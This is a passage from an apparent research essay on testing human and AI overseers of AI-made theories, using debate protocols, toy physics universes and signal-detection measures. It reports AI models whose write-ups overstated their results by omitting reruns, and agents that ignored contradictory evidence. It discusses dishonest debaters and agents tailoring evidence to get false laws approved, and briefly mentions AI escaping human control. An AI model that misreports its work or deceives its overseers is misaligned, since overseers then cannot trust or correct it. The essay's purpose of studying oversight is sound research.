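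The judge in this example is also rather naive. It ignores claims that nobody raised and infers nothing from a debater's choice of one claim over another. Kovařík and Carey make the same simplification. A human judge might wonder why the timer's defender attacked the neighbour's eyesight and ignored the lamp's ordinary behaviour.

More elaborate versions would let debaters attach signals to claims, such as a probability or a request for more evidence. The judge would evaluate a limited number of claims, and a search program would look for rules that bring the final probability close to the one calculated from the whole network. In the lamp example, a good rule would ensure that the judge sees both A and C.

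### When the fully informed judge is wrong

The developers define the truth in a debate as what the judge would conclude after hearing every possible argument. In the example, that is a 63% probability of a timer. But the lamp actually has a light sensor and no timer. If the neighbour did see it come on in the storm, C is false and the judge was wrong to find it so plausible. By the developers' definition, the short debate was off by 28 percentage points and a debate that raised every claim would be exactly right. Yet the short debate left the judge leaning towards the real law, while the full debate would leave the judge leaning towards a timer.

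A physical toy universe doesn't have this problem, because the simulator runs on the sensor regardless of what a judge concludes. The developers' definition can show that a judge has seen too little, but not that the judge misinterprets what it has seen. Misinterpretation is at least as worrying for an overseer of AI-made theories. The judges in the ARC puzzles had the examples in front of them and still approved rules that the examples contradicted.

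The proofs have a related weakness. Li and colleagues use human judgments to settle the simplest sub-claims, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they haven't solved.

Kovařík and Carey keep the facts of the world separate from the judge's belief and measure how far the winning answer is from the facts. They also suggest representing claims as a network. A builder could combine the two ideas by using one network to generate the facts and another, with deliberate mistakes, for the judge's opinions. The builder could then count how often a method leads the judge to a false conclusion even after every relevant claim has come up.

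A proposed version partly addresses this by adding experiments. Running an experiment uses resources, its result is fixed before the debate begins, and a method scores well if it predicts the important results using few resources. But the results come from the same network as the claims. If the judge's opinions also come from that network, they are right on average by construction, so experiments that the whole network gives a 70% chance of working do work 70% of the time. Real overseers can't count on being so well calibrated.

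### Would the rankings match those from language models?

Nobody knows yet whether an artificial network would rank debate methods in the same order as experiments with real language models. The developers call finding out the most important next milestone. A match would be convincing only if it covered more than a few methods. Three methods have only six possible orders, so a random ranking would match one time in six. With five methods, it would match one time in 120.

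The experiments with language models may also measure something different from artificial networks. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, rebuttals added almost nothing to the judges' verdicts, but the paper cautions that they could still be valuable for training. Agents in an artificial network train under each set of rules, so if rebuttals ranked highly there, that ranking might be correct for training even though it disagreed with the existing results.

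The choice of judge can also change how the methods rank. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* compared the two methods on a small scale, using image classification. With a fixed judge, consultancy got worse as the AI became more capable, while debate held steady. When the judges were trained too, the two methods did about equally well. The simplest network debate has a fixed judge, which could make debate look better than it would with a judge that learns.

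Another mismatch is that the debaters in that version know every argument. A real debater may know that an opponent's case contains an error but be unable to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims the number is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but finding the range with a factor could take impossibly long. Debaters who see the whole network can't have this problem. The developers suggest making some arguments harder to think of, which would help only if the difficulty resembles that of real arguments.

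The mathematical version also still needs a test outside its own world. The developers propose letting the small trained agents direct language models that do the proving, but they haven't tried it. *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents*, by Constantine, Pan and Ganesh, reports early results from language models that prove theorems under market incentives. Their experiment tests whether competition produces more profitable groups of agents, so it doesn't check the artificial network's ranking of rules.

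Even a good match would be established only on problems small enough for people to mark. The developers can generate a network a thousand times larger, but they would have to assume that arguments about much harder problems are connected in the same way. They warn that a debate method could do very well where arguments form tight clusters and very badly where they don't. If superhuman research has a different structure, tests on a larger network of the familiar kind would give precise results that don't apply to that research.

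## How a toy universe could be used to score overseers

Researchers could use a physical toy universe to grade overseers, because its hidden law doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. They would check each overseer's verdict on an AI agent's explanation against that law.

Engineers test rocket parts in vacuum chambers and on vibrating rigs because launching a rocket is an expensive way to find a weak joint. Testing overseers can similarly reveal whether they are easily fooled before anyone relies on an AI's theory that they approved. Nobody can grade their verdicts on a theory whose truth is unknown, so the test uses an easier problem, called a testbed, whose answer the grader knows and the overseers don't. The grade reflects the method of oversight more than any particular AI.

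A testbed can mislead if people can do well on it without the skill it is meant to test. Suppose researchers plant secret triggers in AI models to test tools that search for them. If every trigger is a short, simple pattern, a tool that looks only for simple patterns will score well but later miss a complicated one. A test of overseers has a similar problem, because overseers can often reject a bad law without understanding it.

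The design below combines parts that researchers have tried separately. No published study appears to have run the whole test on laws proposed by AI.

### The closest study so far

The closest study with human participants is *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It showed 200 people jagged curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch contained an added peak or an added valley. Similar bumps elsewhere on the curve did not affect the class. Highlighting marked the stretch that the AI had supposedly used, but for three of the four groups it was shifted sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. Participants practised on 20 curves with answers, then predicted the AI's choice for 20 more.

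People with accurate highlighting averaged 69% and those with the worst highlighting averaged 52.5%, where guessing would score 50%. Of the 51 people with accurate highlighting, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 choices correctly, but only 12 of those 23 could correctly describe the pattern the AI used. Nine described a wrong pattern and two reported none. Baer and colleagues point out that some may have grasped the pattern without being able to describe it. People's own sense of understanding was unreliable. In the group with the worst highlighting, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

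This study had a hidden rule, explanations of known accuracy, and participants who couldn't rely on prior knowledge. But the researchers wrote both the rule and the explanations, so no AI discovered anything. Participants also had no option to reject an explanation, whereas an overseer has to decide whether to accept or reject one.

### Worlds that the overseers can't solve

The builder first has to check that the overseers couldn't have found the law themselves. Otherwise, a good score might only mean that they worked out the answer and compared it with the agent's. To check this, the builder would give a separate group of similar people the same data or number of experiments as the agent, and as much time as the overseers, but no report. A world qualifies if hardly any of these people find the law and the agent sometimes does.

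People find it hard to discover the laws even in small worlds. None of Garavan's students found all eight rules of their artificial universe in two hours. But a small trial can't prove that a world is unsolvable, because even if none of 30 people finds the law, the true success rate could be nearly 10%.

Elasky and colleagues similarly checked how well the AI judges in their debate experiments could solve the problems alone. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the visual puzzles, while the model it judged, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%. The gap was much narrower in programming, where one judge solved 65% of the problems and the model it judged solved 74%. That judge could have reached many of its verdicts by solving the problems itself.

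Several worlds are better than one, because overseers' scores on 60 reports about a single world would mostly reflect how hard that world is. Ten worlds, each with three right and three wrong reports, would give 30 of each kind. Each overseer should judge only one report per world, since two reports that propose different laws for the same world can't both be right.

### Right and wrong reports

The reports should come from real runs, even though inventing the wrong ones would be quicker. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers that check hardware designs, found that artificially planted bugs concealed how often the reviewers missed real ones. An invented wrong law might also be too easy to spot, since no agent ever found it convincing.

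The most useful wrong reports contain laws that predict well, such as the linear drag law that one of Chauhan's agents submitted. The set also needs reports on worlds with ordinary physics, like LongChang's normal scene, to test whether overseers reject false claims of discovery.

Right reports may be scarce. The rates that Yang and colleagues published for LongChang imply that only 25 of 504 reports on altered scenes named the right law, and that 15 of those came from two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. If most of the right reports in a test came from one model, an overseer could score well by learning to recognise that model's style. The builder should remove the models' names and, where possible, take the right and wrong reports on a world from the same model.

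A program can label the formulas as right or wrong. An LLM judge could label the written explanations if people who know the law then recheck a sample, as Huang and colleagues did. The builder also has to decide in advance how to treat a report that gives the right law but defends it with false claims. The builder could, for example, ask overseers about the law and the evidence separately.

### What each group of overseers receives

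The builder would assign overseers at random to groups that get different kinds of help.

| Group | What the overseers get | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | The law and the written explanation | They accept whatever sounds plausible |
| Data | The report and the agent's measurements | The measurements may favour the agent's law |
| Experiments | The report and a fixed number of experiments | They may run only experiments that they expect to confirm the law |
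| Critic or debate | The report, the data and AI arguments about them | They may believe the arguments without checking them |

An experiment by Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, illustrates the problem with the data. They asked 557 people to find a hidden rule about three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. A chatbot supplied two more examples, and people stated their best guess after each. When the examples came from a random list, 29.5% of people found the rule, compared with 5.9% under the chatbot's default behaviour.

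A person who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, because that sequence fits both the guess and the true rule. A random example such as 4-18-10 would expose the mistake. Batista and Griffiths prove that even a perfectly rational person gains confidence without getting closer to the truth if the examples depend on their guess and they don't realise it. An overseer who sees only the measurements an agent chose could be in the same position. To find out how much this matters, a second data group could get measurements that the agent didn't choose.

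*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) has a setup that the experiments group could follow. One of its AI agents receives a proposed hidden rule and a fresh copy of the simulated world that the rule describes. The agent acts in that world, then must accept, revise or reject the rule without seeing any score.

Overseers may waste experiments trying to confirm the proposed law. In 1,200 rule-discovery games played by language models, *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) found that players who ran a larger share of confirming tests were much less likely to find the rule. An overseer, who starts with a finished proposal, may be even more tempted to confirm it. The builder could record every experiment and check whether each one could have contradicted the proposed law. The builder could also give another group the same number of randomly chosen experiments,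 much as Wiemann and colleagues did with their agents, to separate the value of choosing experiments from the value of having more data.

### Why forecasts shouldn't settle everything

Suppose a test has 30 right laws, which all forecast well, and 30 wrong ones, of which 24 forecast badly. A short program that accepts any law with a small forecast error would judge 54 of the 60 reports correctly without using their explanations. Overseers with data can check forecast errors too, so their scores would be weak evidence of whether they understood the reports.

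That may be acceptable when people only need forecasts under familiar conditions, but Ding and colleagues point out that a wrong mechanism can produce a correct number.

The builder can remove the shortcut by choosing reports so that half of the right laws and half of the wrong ones forecast well. The program would then accept 15 right laws and 15 wrong ones, no better than chance. Such a set is possible because Chauhan's trials produced both right and wrong laws that forecast well and both kinds that forecast badly, although right laws that forecast badly may be hard to find in some worlds.

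The test then needs claims that overseers can't settle from the available forecasts. One example is the false claim that the disease in BoxingGym's infection world is contagious, which overseers could test only by isolating the sick. The builder can work out the result of such an experiment from the simulator's code, or add the experiment and run it after the overseers have given their verdicts. Real overseers may also have to decide without the decisive experiment, when it is too expensive or dangerous to run beforehand. Eulig suggests a related test for agents that runs them under conditions where a measurement no longer means what it usually does and scores whether they notice.

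The material that overseers receive must still contain some evidence about such a claim, like the fitted exponent in the drag agent's working. If it contains none, the overseers can only guess, and every oversight method will appear to fail. The builder can check that the evidence is there by giving the same material to people who know the hidden law and asking them to point to it.

When overseers can run experiments, any claim they manage to settle becomes a question about forecasts again. But to work out which forecast matters, they need to understand what the explanation implies.

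### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a problem in signal detection, the study of how well people can tell a signal from noise. In the toy universe, the signal is a correct report. An overseer's hit rate is the share of correct reports they accept, and their false-alarm rate is the share of incorrect reports they accept. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses similar definitions for people advised by an AI.

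The two rates combine into one measure of how well the overseer tells right from wrong:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. A proportion of 50% is at the centre, so its $z$ is 0, while 80% has a $z$ of 0.84 and 20% has −0.84. $d'$ can be pictured as the distance, in standard deviations, between the peaks of two bell curves of the same width. One curve shows how convincing the overseer finds right reports, and the other shows the same for wrong reports. When $d'$ is 0, the overseer can't tell right reports from wrong ones.

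These invented results compare overseers who had no help with overseers who had a critic:

| | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|
| Right reports accepted | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Wrong reports accepted | 15 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| $d'$ | 0.84 | 1.68 |
| Share of accepted reports that are right, if half of all reports are right | 62% | 80% |
| The same, if a quarter are right | 35% | 57% |
| The same, if one in 20 is right | 8% | 17% |

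The last two rows matter because a real agent may be wrong far more often than half the time. Claude Opus 4.7 passed about a quarter of the DiscoverPhysics worlds on a single attempt, and about one in 20 of the LongChang reports named the right law. If a quarter of reports are right, the share for unaided overseers is

$$\frac{0.25\times0.8}{0.25\times0.8+0.75\times0.5}\approx 0.35$$

The same calculation with a false-alarm rate of 0.2 gives 57%. The critic therefore helps a great deal, but 43% of the theories that the aided overseers approve are still wrong.

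The participants in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues would have been more accurate if they had accepted every report, but doing so scores zero on $d'$ because it makes the hit rate and the false-alarm rate equal. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes $z$ infinite, but *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of reports accepted and 1 to the number judged when calculating each rate. An overseer who correctly judges five right and five wrong reports then has a hit rate of 5.5/6, a false-alarm rate of 0.5/6 and a $d'$ of 2.77.

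### Leniency and sample size

Overseers can also differ in how much evidence they demand. Signal detection theory measures this with the criterion:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\text{hit rate})+z(\text{false-alarm rate})\big]$$

A negative $c$ means the overseer leans towards accepting. In the example, $c$ is −0.42 for the unaided overseers and 0 for the aided ones, so the critic made them stricter as well as better at telling right from wrong.

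Strictness alone can make an overseer look good. An overseer with the unaided $d'$ of 0.84 could demand so much evidence that they accept only 19% of right reports and 4% of wrong ones. If a quarter of all reports are right, about 60% of those they accept would be right, slightly more than with the critic's help. But they would also reject four-fifths of the right reports. Test results should therefore include both $d'$ and the criterion.

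In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, and gave some of them recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People with recommendations shifted their criterion, accepting themes on weaker evidence. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this change, because neither accuracy nor $d'$ differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their knowledge had no effect on how much evidence they demanded.

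Thirty reports of each kind would be a small sample. The 95% margin on a rate of 50% is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}}\approx 0.18$$

or 18 percentage points either way. The margin on the difference between the two groups' $d'$ is about 1, which is larger than the difference itself, so the critic's apparent benefit could be chance. Detecting a true difference of that size four times out of five would take about 85 reports of each kind in each group.

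Even this assumes that every verdict is independent, but verdicts from the same person or on the same report are not. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) tested whether people could distinguish AI teammates from human ones, and estimated its margins for $d'$ by repeatedly resampling the results. A test of overseers could do the same, provided it resampled people and reports with all their verdicts, rather than single verdicts.

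### People and weaker AIs

Weaker AIs are attractive stand-ins for people because they could supply thousands of verdicts at little cost. But an oversight method may affect AIs and people differently.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human and AI judges on questions about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Each judge answered before and after seeing the AI's arguments. This would be useful in any test of overseers because it gives every judge an unaided baseline. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Among people who instead questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

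The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give the final figure a margin of error of about ten points. The group also scored below the 50% expected from guessing before the debate, so some of the rise could be a return to chance. A control group that answered twice with nothing in between would help settle this.

Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%. Because the models started with such high scores, they were poor substitutes for people who didn't know the answers. Carro and colleagues also told models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic, which lowered their starting scores to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by ten points but didn't raise Claude Sonnet 4's. Anyone who had tried debate only on Claude Sonnet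 4 would have dropped a method that seems to help people. A toy universe with altered laws wouldn't need the assigned beliefs, because neither the people nor the models would know the answer.

AI overseers may also be too strict or too lenient in ways that people aren't. The reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* rarely missed a bug but often rejected correct designs, while Elasky and colleagues' judges more often approved wrong answers. So an AI's hit and false-alarm rates are weak evidence of a person's.

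A stand-in might still rank oversight methods correctly. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a condition under which it must. If $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are people's average scores with two methods, and $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ are the amounts by which the AI's scores differ from them, the AI will put the methods in the same order as people whenever

$$|\epsilon_i-\epsilon_j| < |\mu_i-\mu_j|$$

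Suppose people accept 50% of wrong reports without help and 35% with a critic, while an AI used in their place accepts 20% and 15%. The AI's rates are 30 and 20 points too low, but testing with it would still show that the critic helps, because those errors differ by only 10 points and the methods differ by 15. If the AI instead accepted 20% and 25%, its errors would differ by 20 points, and the critic would wrongly appear to hurt. An AI is therefore most likely to be misleading when the methods perform similarly.

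Kenny and colleagues compared 14 models with people in versions of five earlier studies of explanations. The average correlation between the models' rankings and people's was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, but it varied a lot. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human order exactly in a study of how well explanations teach, but scored −0.5 in one where explanations were meant to help people improve a model. Weaker AIs could reasonably screen many versions of an oversight method before people test the best few. People should also test one or two that the AIs ranked low, in case a method works only for people.

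### What would count against an oversight method

Before running the test, the researchers should decide on the smallest improvement worth having, such as 0.5 on $d'$. Baer and colleagues similarly treated a drop in accuracy as unimportant only if the data ruled out a drop of ten points or more. By that standard, their comparison between 85% and 100% accurate highlighting was inconclusive, because the data could neither confirm a drop nor rule out one that large.

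A test of an oversight method that found no benefit with 30 reports of each kind would also be inconclusive. With about 110 of each kind per group, a measured benefit of zero would rule out an improvement of 0.5 and count against the method. An improvement that disappears once the reports are balanced for forecast accuracy would count against it too, because a simple program could have provided the same improvement. A benefit that appears only in worlds some overseers could solve would be of little use for supervising an AI that knows more than they do.

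An average can also hide a serious failure. Suppose 10 of the 30 wrong reports are subtle and 20 are crude, and unaided overseers accept half of each. With a critic, they accept only one of the crude reports but eight of the subtle ones, perhaps because they trust a report more when the critic raises no objection. They now accept nine wrong reports instead of 15, so if the hit rate stays at 80%, $d'$ rises from 0.84 to 1.37. But a stronger agent would probably make fewer crude mistakes. If all its mistakes were subtle, overseers with the critic would accept 80% of both right and wrong reports, and their $d'$ would be zero. The builder should therefore publish the results for each type of wrong report.

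All these reports come from agents that were trying to find the law. An agent trying to get a false law approved might tailor its evidence and wording to the overseer. The builder could have agents argue for laws they know to be false and calculate the agent score difference that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed. If agents score as well by lying as by being honest under some method, a high $d'$ on honest mistakes is no reason to trust that method with a dishonest agent.

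## What toy universes leave out

An overseer who does well in a toy universe might still do badly in a laboratory, because real research is harder in ways that a builder can only partly copy.

### People wrote the laws

A person can state every hidden law in these tests, but the worry about oversight concerns ideas that no person has had, like the "alien science" that Anthropic describes. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) points out that philosophers of science could once treat discovery and understanding as a single human practice. If machines make discoveries, someone has to express those discoveries in terms that human scientists can understand. Toy universes mostly skip that step because their builders already know how to describe the laws in such terms.

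A builder could reply that the law only has to be new to the overseers in the test. People who have never heard of screening could judge reports on the yukawa world, to show whether they can tell a sound account of an unfamiliar idea from an unsound one. A rule that a person wrote can also have consequences that nobody foresaw. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Conway guessed in 1970 that no starting pattern could grow for ever, but before the end of the year a team at MIT had found one that does. Overseers could judge claims about such consequences, and the builder could check many of them by running the simulator.

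These replies are only partial. Teachers worked out long ago how to explain screening to beginners, and the agent has probably read their explanations. Claims about the Game of Life are still about cells on a grid. If an AI's theory required a concept as new as entropy once was, overseers would have to learn it from the same AI whose theory they were judging, and no one has used a toy universe to test whether they could.

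### Experiments are cheap and decisive

In LongChang's colour scene, one collision ruled out a rival theory and took one of 100 turns. Real experiments can take months and be much less conclusive.

Builders can at least make experiments scarce. Ríos-García and colleagues tested agents in eight scientific domains, several of them simulated. In one, the agent identifies metal ions in a limited sample of solution by adding reagents and watching for colours and precipitates. In another, it works out a molecule's structure from several kinds of spectra, one of which counts as expensive.

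But the agents ignored evidence they did get in 68% of all sessions, and in 60% even when the task was to form and test hypotheses. They revised a belief in response to a contradictory result in only 26% of all sessions. Scoring the final answer can't reveal this, because an agent can ignore a contradictory result and still end up right. An overseer can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, so builders should also check how overseers reached their verdicts.

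The three models in that study, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, are well behind current models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the sessions, although its labels matched those of human experts 95.7% of the time on a sample of 25.

Ambiguous results are harder to build into a toy universe than scarce ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after small tests, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. One agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no signal of that kind could work, which one of the original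 authors called "a huge leap".

Suppose a hypothesis has an even chance of being true. A small experiment would detect the effect 30% of the time if it is real, and would give a false positive 5% of the time if it isn't. If the experiment finds nothing, the chance that the hypothesis is true becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times0.7}{0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.95}\approx0.42$$

When a small experiment fails to find an effect that a theory predicts, the theory's probability may fall only from 50% to 42%. The same result from an experiment large enough to detect the effect 95% of the time would lower it to 5%. Overseers who have practised in toy universes where one test is decisive might treat both results as refutations. A builder could include some weak experiments and see whether overseers notice how little the results prove.

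### Instruments never mislead

Readings in these worlds are either exact or randomly noisy, so they leave out systematic errors, which averaging doesn't remove. If each reading is randomly off by about 5%, the average of 100 independent readings is off by about 0.5%, but the average from a scale that reads 5% too high is still 5% too high. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and they got the same answer when they repeated the measurement. The main cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable.

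A builder could easily add a biased sensor and see whether overseers ask for a second instrument. But a builder can only plant faults they have thought of.

Simulators that scientists use in their own research have faults that nobody planted. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 partly solved problems from current science, most with a simulator for running experiments. One problem was to explain why different models of the same fusion reactor predict different power outputs. Claude Fable 5.1 recognised that part of what it saw might come from the program's numerical settings and not from the physics. It could have checked by lowering one of those settings but never did. An overseer would need to notice that the check was missing.

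### Each question has one agreed answer

Nobody knows the full answer to EurekaBench's problems, so Geng and colleagues couldn't compare an agent's theory with a hidden law. They scored the theory's forecasts on held-out data and checked whether it broke any basic assumption of its field. They also worked with scientists in each field to write 306 yes-or-no questions about insights that a perfect theory should provide. For example, a theory about Antarctic ice shelves should explain why ice deforms differently under compression and extension. Two AI judges answered the questions, and they could run experiments to find the answers.

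| | Predictive accuracy | Insight score | Theories that broke a basic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The two leading agents almost matched human scientists at prediction but scored far lower on insight. (The paper's abstract has agents surpassing people at prediction, but these averages don't.)

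Some of the gap in insight comes from how the test works. Many of the questions draw on what human scientists had already found, so the human theories were bound to answer a lot of them. An agent that discovered something else would get no credit for it. The agents also had four hours per problem, while the human score reflects all the progress scientists have made so far. When Geng and colleagues showed Claude Fable 5.1 the questions in advance for two problems, the insight part of its overall score rose by 32.5 and 15.8 points, so it could evidently answer more of them once it knew what people wanted to know.

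The insight score also partly reflects the judges' own work. When the judges couldn't use the simulators, Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%, so nearly half of its credit depended on what a judge could work out from its theory by experimenting. Reviews by human experts suggest that the judges were sometimes too generous. A fusion scientist thought Claude Fable 5.1's work on the reactor problem was the best of the submissions they had seen, but closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's.

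A builder could use this approach and ask overseers what follows from a theory as well as whether it is true. Someone would still have to choose the questions, and experts often disagree about what counts as good research. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

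Kirgis and colleagues asked researchers who wrote the original papers to grade the agents' versions. The reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. They may have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Two papers is also a tiny sample, though an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when it tried one of the questions.

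AI reviewers found many of the flaws the human experts found, but they listed the most damaging ones among many minor ones. The agents then added caveats when they should have changed their approach. A verdict of right or wrong doesn't test whether an overseer can tell which flaw is fatal, so the builder of a toy universe might also ask overseers to name the most serious problem with each report.

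The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it has good judgment or rejects everything, because both papers were bad. A test in a toy universe can include correct reports to see whether the reviewer accepts them.

### The overseer sees the whole record

A builder can give overseers a complete record of the agent's experiments, but real research often reaches them as a polished write-up.

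*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method for training AI models. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gains, after an adjustment for how much it slowed down training. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

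Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above its true level. Claude Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how new their methods were.

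Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so an overseer who checked them sentence by sentence could have missed the problem, which was visible in the models' transcripts. A builder could measure how much such omissions matter by giving some overseers only the write-up and others the full record. Overseers may also find honest mistakes easier to spot than explanations designed to mislead them.

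### The answer key can be wrong

Experts who write answer keys make mistakes, and two recent studies in physics show how much these can distort the results.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them when it could search the web. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the specialists rechecked them and found that GPT-6 Astra was right each time and their own solutions had subtle errors. Two other questions did not fully specify their conventions, so the answer key now allows more than one choice of convention.

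Physicists in a project led by Yale found the same problem on a larger scale. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, reviewed 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks:

| Source of the apparent error | Cases |
|---|---|
| Flawed question or reference answer | 194 |
| Correct answer that the grader rejected | 95 |
| Actual mistake by the model | 19 |

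In one case, the reference answer for the tension in a rope was $\sqrt{6}P/18$ and the model wrote $P/(3\sqrt{6})$. These are equal, but the grading program gave the model zero.

The proportions are so lopsided partly because the models are now so good. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 50 of 1,000 questions, and the grader rejects every answer to those 50. If an agent gets 40% of the other questions wrong, the grader will reject 430 of its answers, and 12% of those rejections will be due to errors in the key. If an agent gets only 2% wrong, the grader will reject 69 answers, and 72% of those rejections will be due to errors in the key. The better the agent or overseer, the more likely it is that a disagreement with the key means the key is wrong.

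The Yale study probably missed some wrong answers that the grader had accepted. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, so their corrected scores for those benchmarks may be somewhat too high.

Builders of toy universes have an advantage over people who write physics problems, because they can read the hidden law in the code instead of deriving it. But they can still write a bad rubric or overlook a consequence of the law, as Chauhan did with the unintended conserved quantity. Before scoring overseers, a builder could have experts re-examine the reports on which the best overseers disagreed with the key. The experts should also check some reports on which everyone agreed, to avoid the blind spot in the Yale study.

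The only TheoPhysEval problem that no agent solved is also the one most like a toy universe. It asks for a differential equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the problem's writer had information the solver lacks, and that the solution depends on some play on the question's wording. A puzzle like this can be hard because the solver has to guess the particular answer its author had in mind, which has little to do with skill in science.

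### The dispute over transfer

Skill at problems with known answers doesn't always carry over to research. In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues wrote that autonomous agents had yet to make a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, despite the near-perfect scores on TheoPhysEval. They point out that a physicist reaches a well-defined calculation only late in a project, after choosing a theory and a question worth asking. Ansari and colleagues tried agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents didn't fully solve any of them. Overseers who check theories well in toy universes might likewise do worse on real theories.

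In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that how well people can evaluate AI-made research depends on the kind of research. He is writing about alignment research, which aims to ensure that AI systems behave as people intend. The easiest work to evaluate has a number that should go up, such as the PGR in Anthropic's experiment. What he calls "normal science" is harder, but people can still ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether it makes new, testable predictions, and whether the mathematics is right. Conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, is the hardest because people mostly have to evaluate it by thinking about it.

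Carlsmith is more optimistic about experimental alignment research than about conceptual work, mainly because experiments and formal proofs give evaluators something firmer than their own judgment, and because people have a much better record of reaching agreement and making progress in the sciences than in philosophy or politics. He adds that automated experimental research could then test and improve the methods for evaluating conceptual work.

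If he is right, toy universes are good practice for a large part of alignment research, since judging a proposed law is normal science on a small scale. They are much worse practice for judging a conceptual argument, because no simulator can show whether the argument's premises are true.

Others think that experiments can't solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith considers common arguments for this view and doesn't find them decisive. One reason for the view is that tests on an AI too weak to escape human control may not show how a stronger one would behave, and nobody can safely test the stronger one. If so, overseers checking an experimental result would also have to judge whether the AI tested is similar enough to the stronger one. That is largely a conceptual question, and overseers can't practice answering it in a toy universe.

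The NeurIPS experiments also cast some doubt on how well people evaluate normal science, since most AI research is experimental and expert committees often disagreed about the same papers. Carlsmith's point about science's record can still hold, because scientists don't rely on one round of review. They repeat experiments, build on results and find mistakes over many years. But an AI that produces research quickly could leave its overseers with much less time to do this.

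One finding does suggest that toy universes can reveal faults that matter elsewhere. In a study by Ríos-García and colleagues, agents reasoned in much the same way in all eight domains, whether they were following a procedure or testing hypotheses. If an agent's bad habits are that general, it will probably show them in a toy universe too. Nobody has shown that overseers' habits are equally general.

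### What a failure or a success would show

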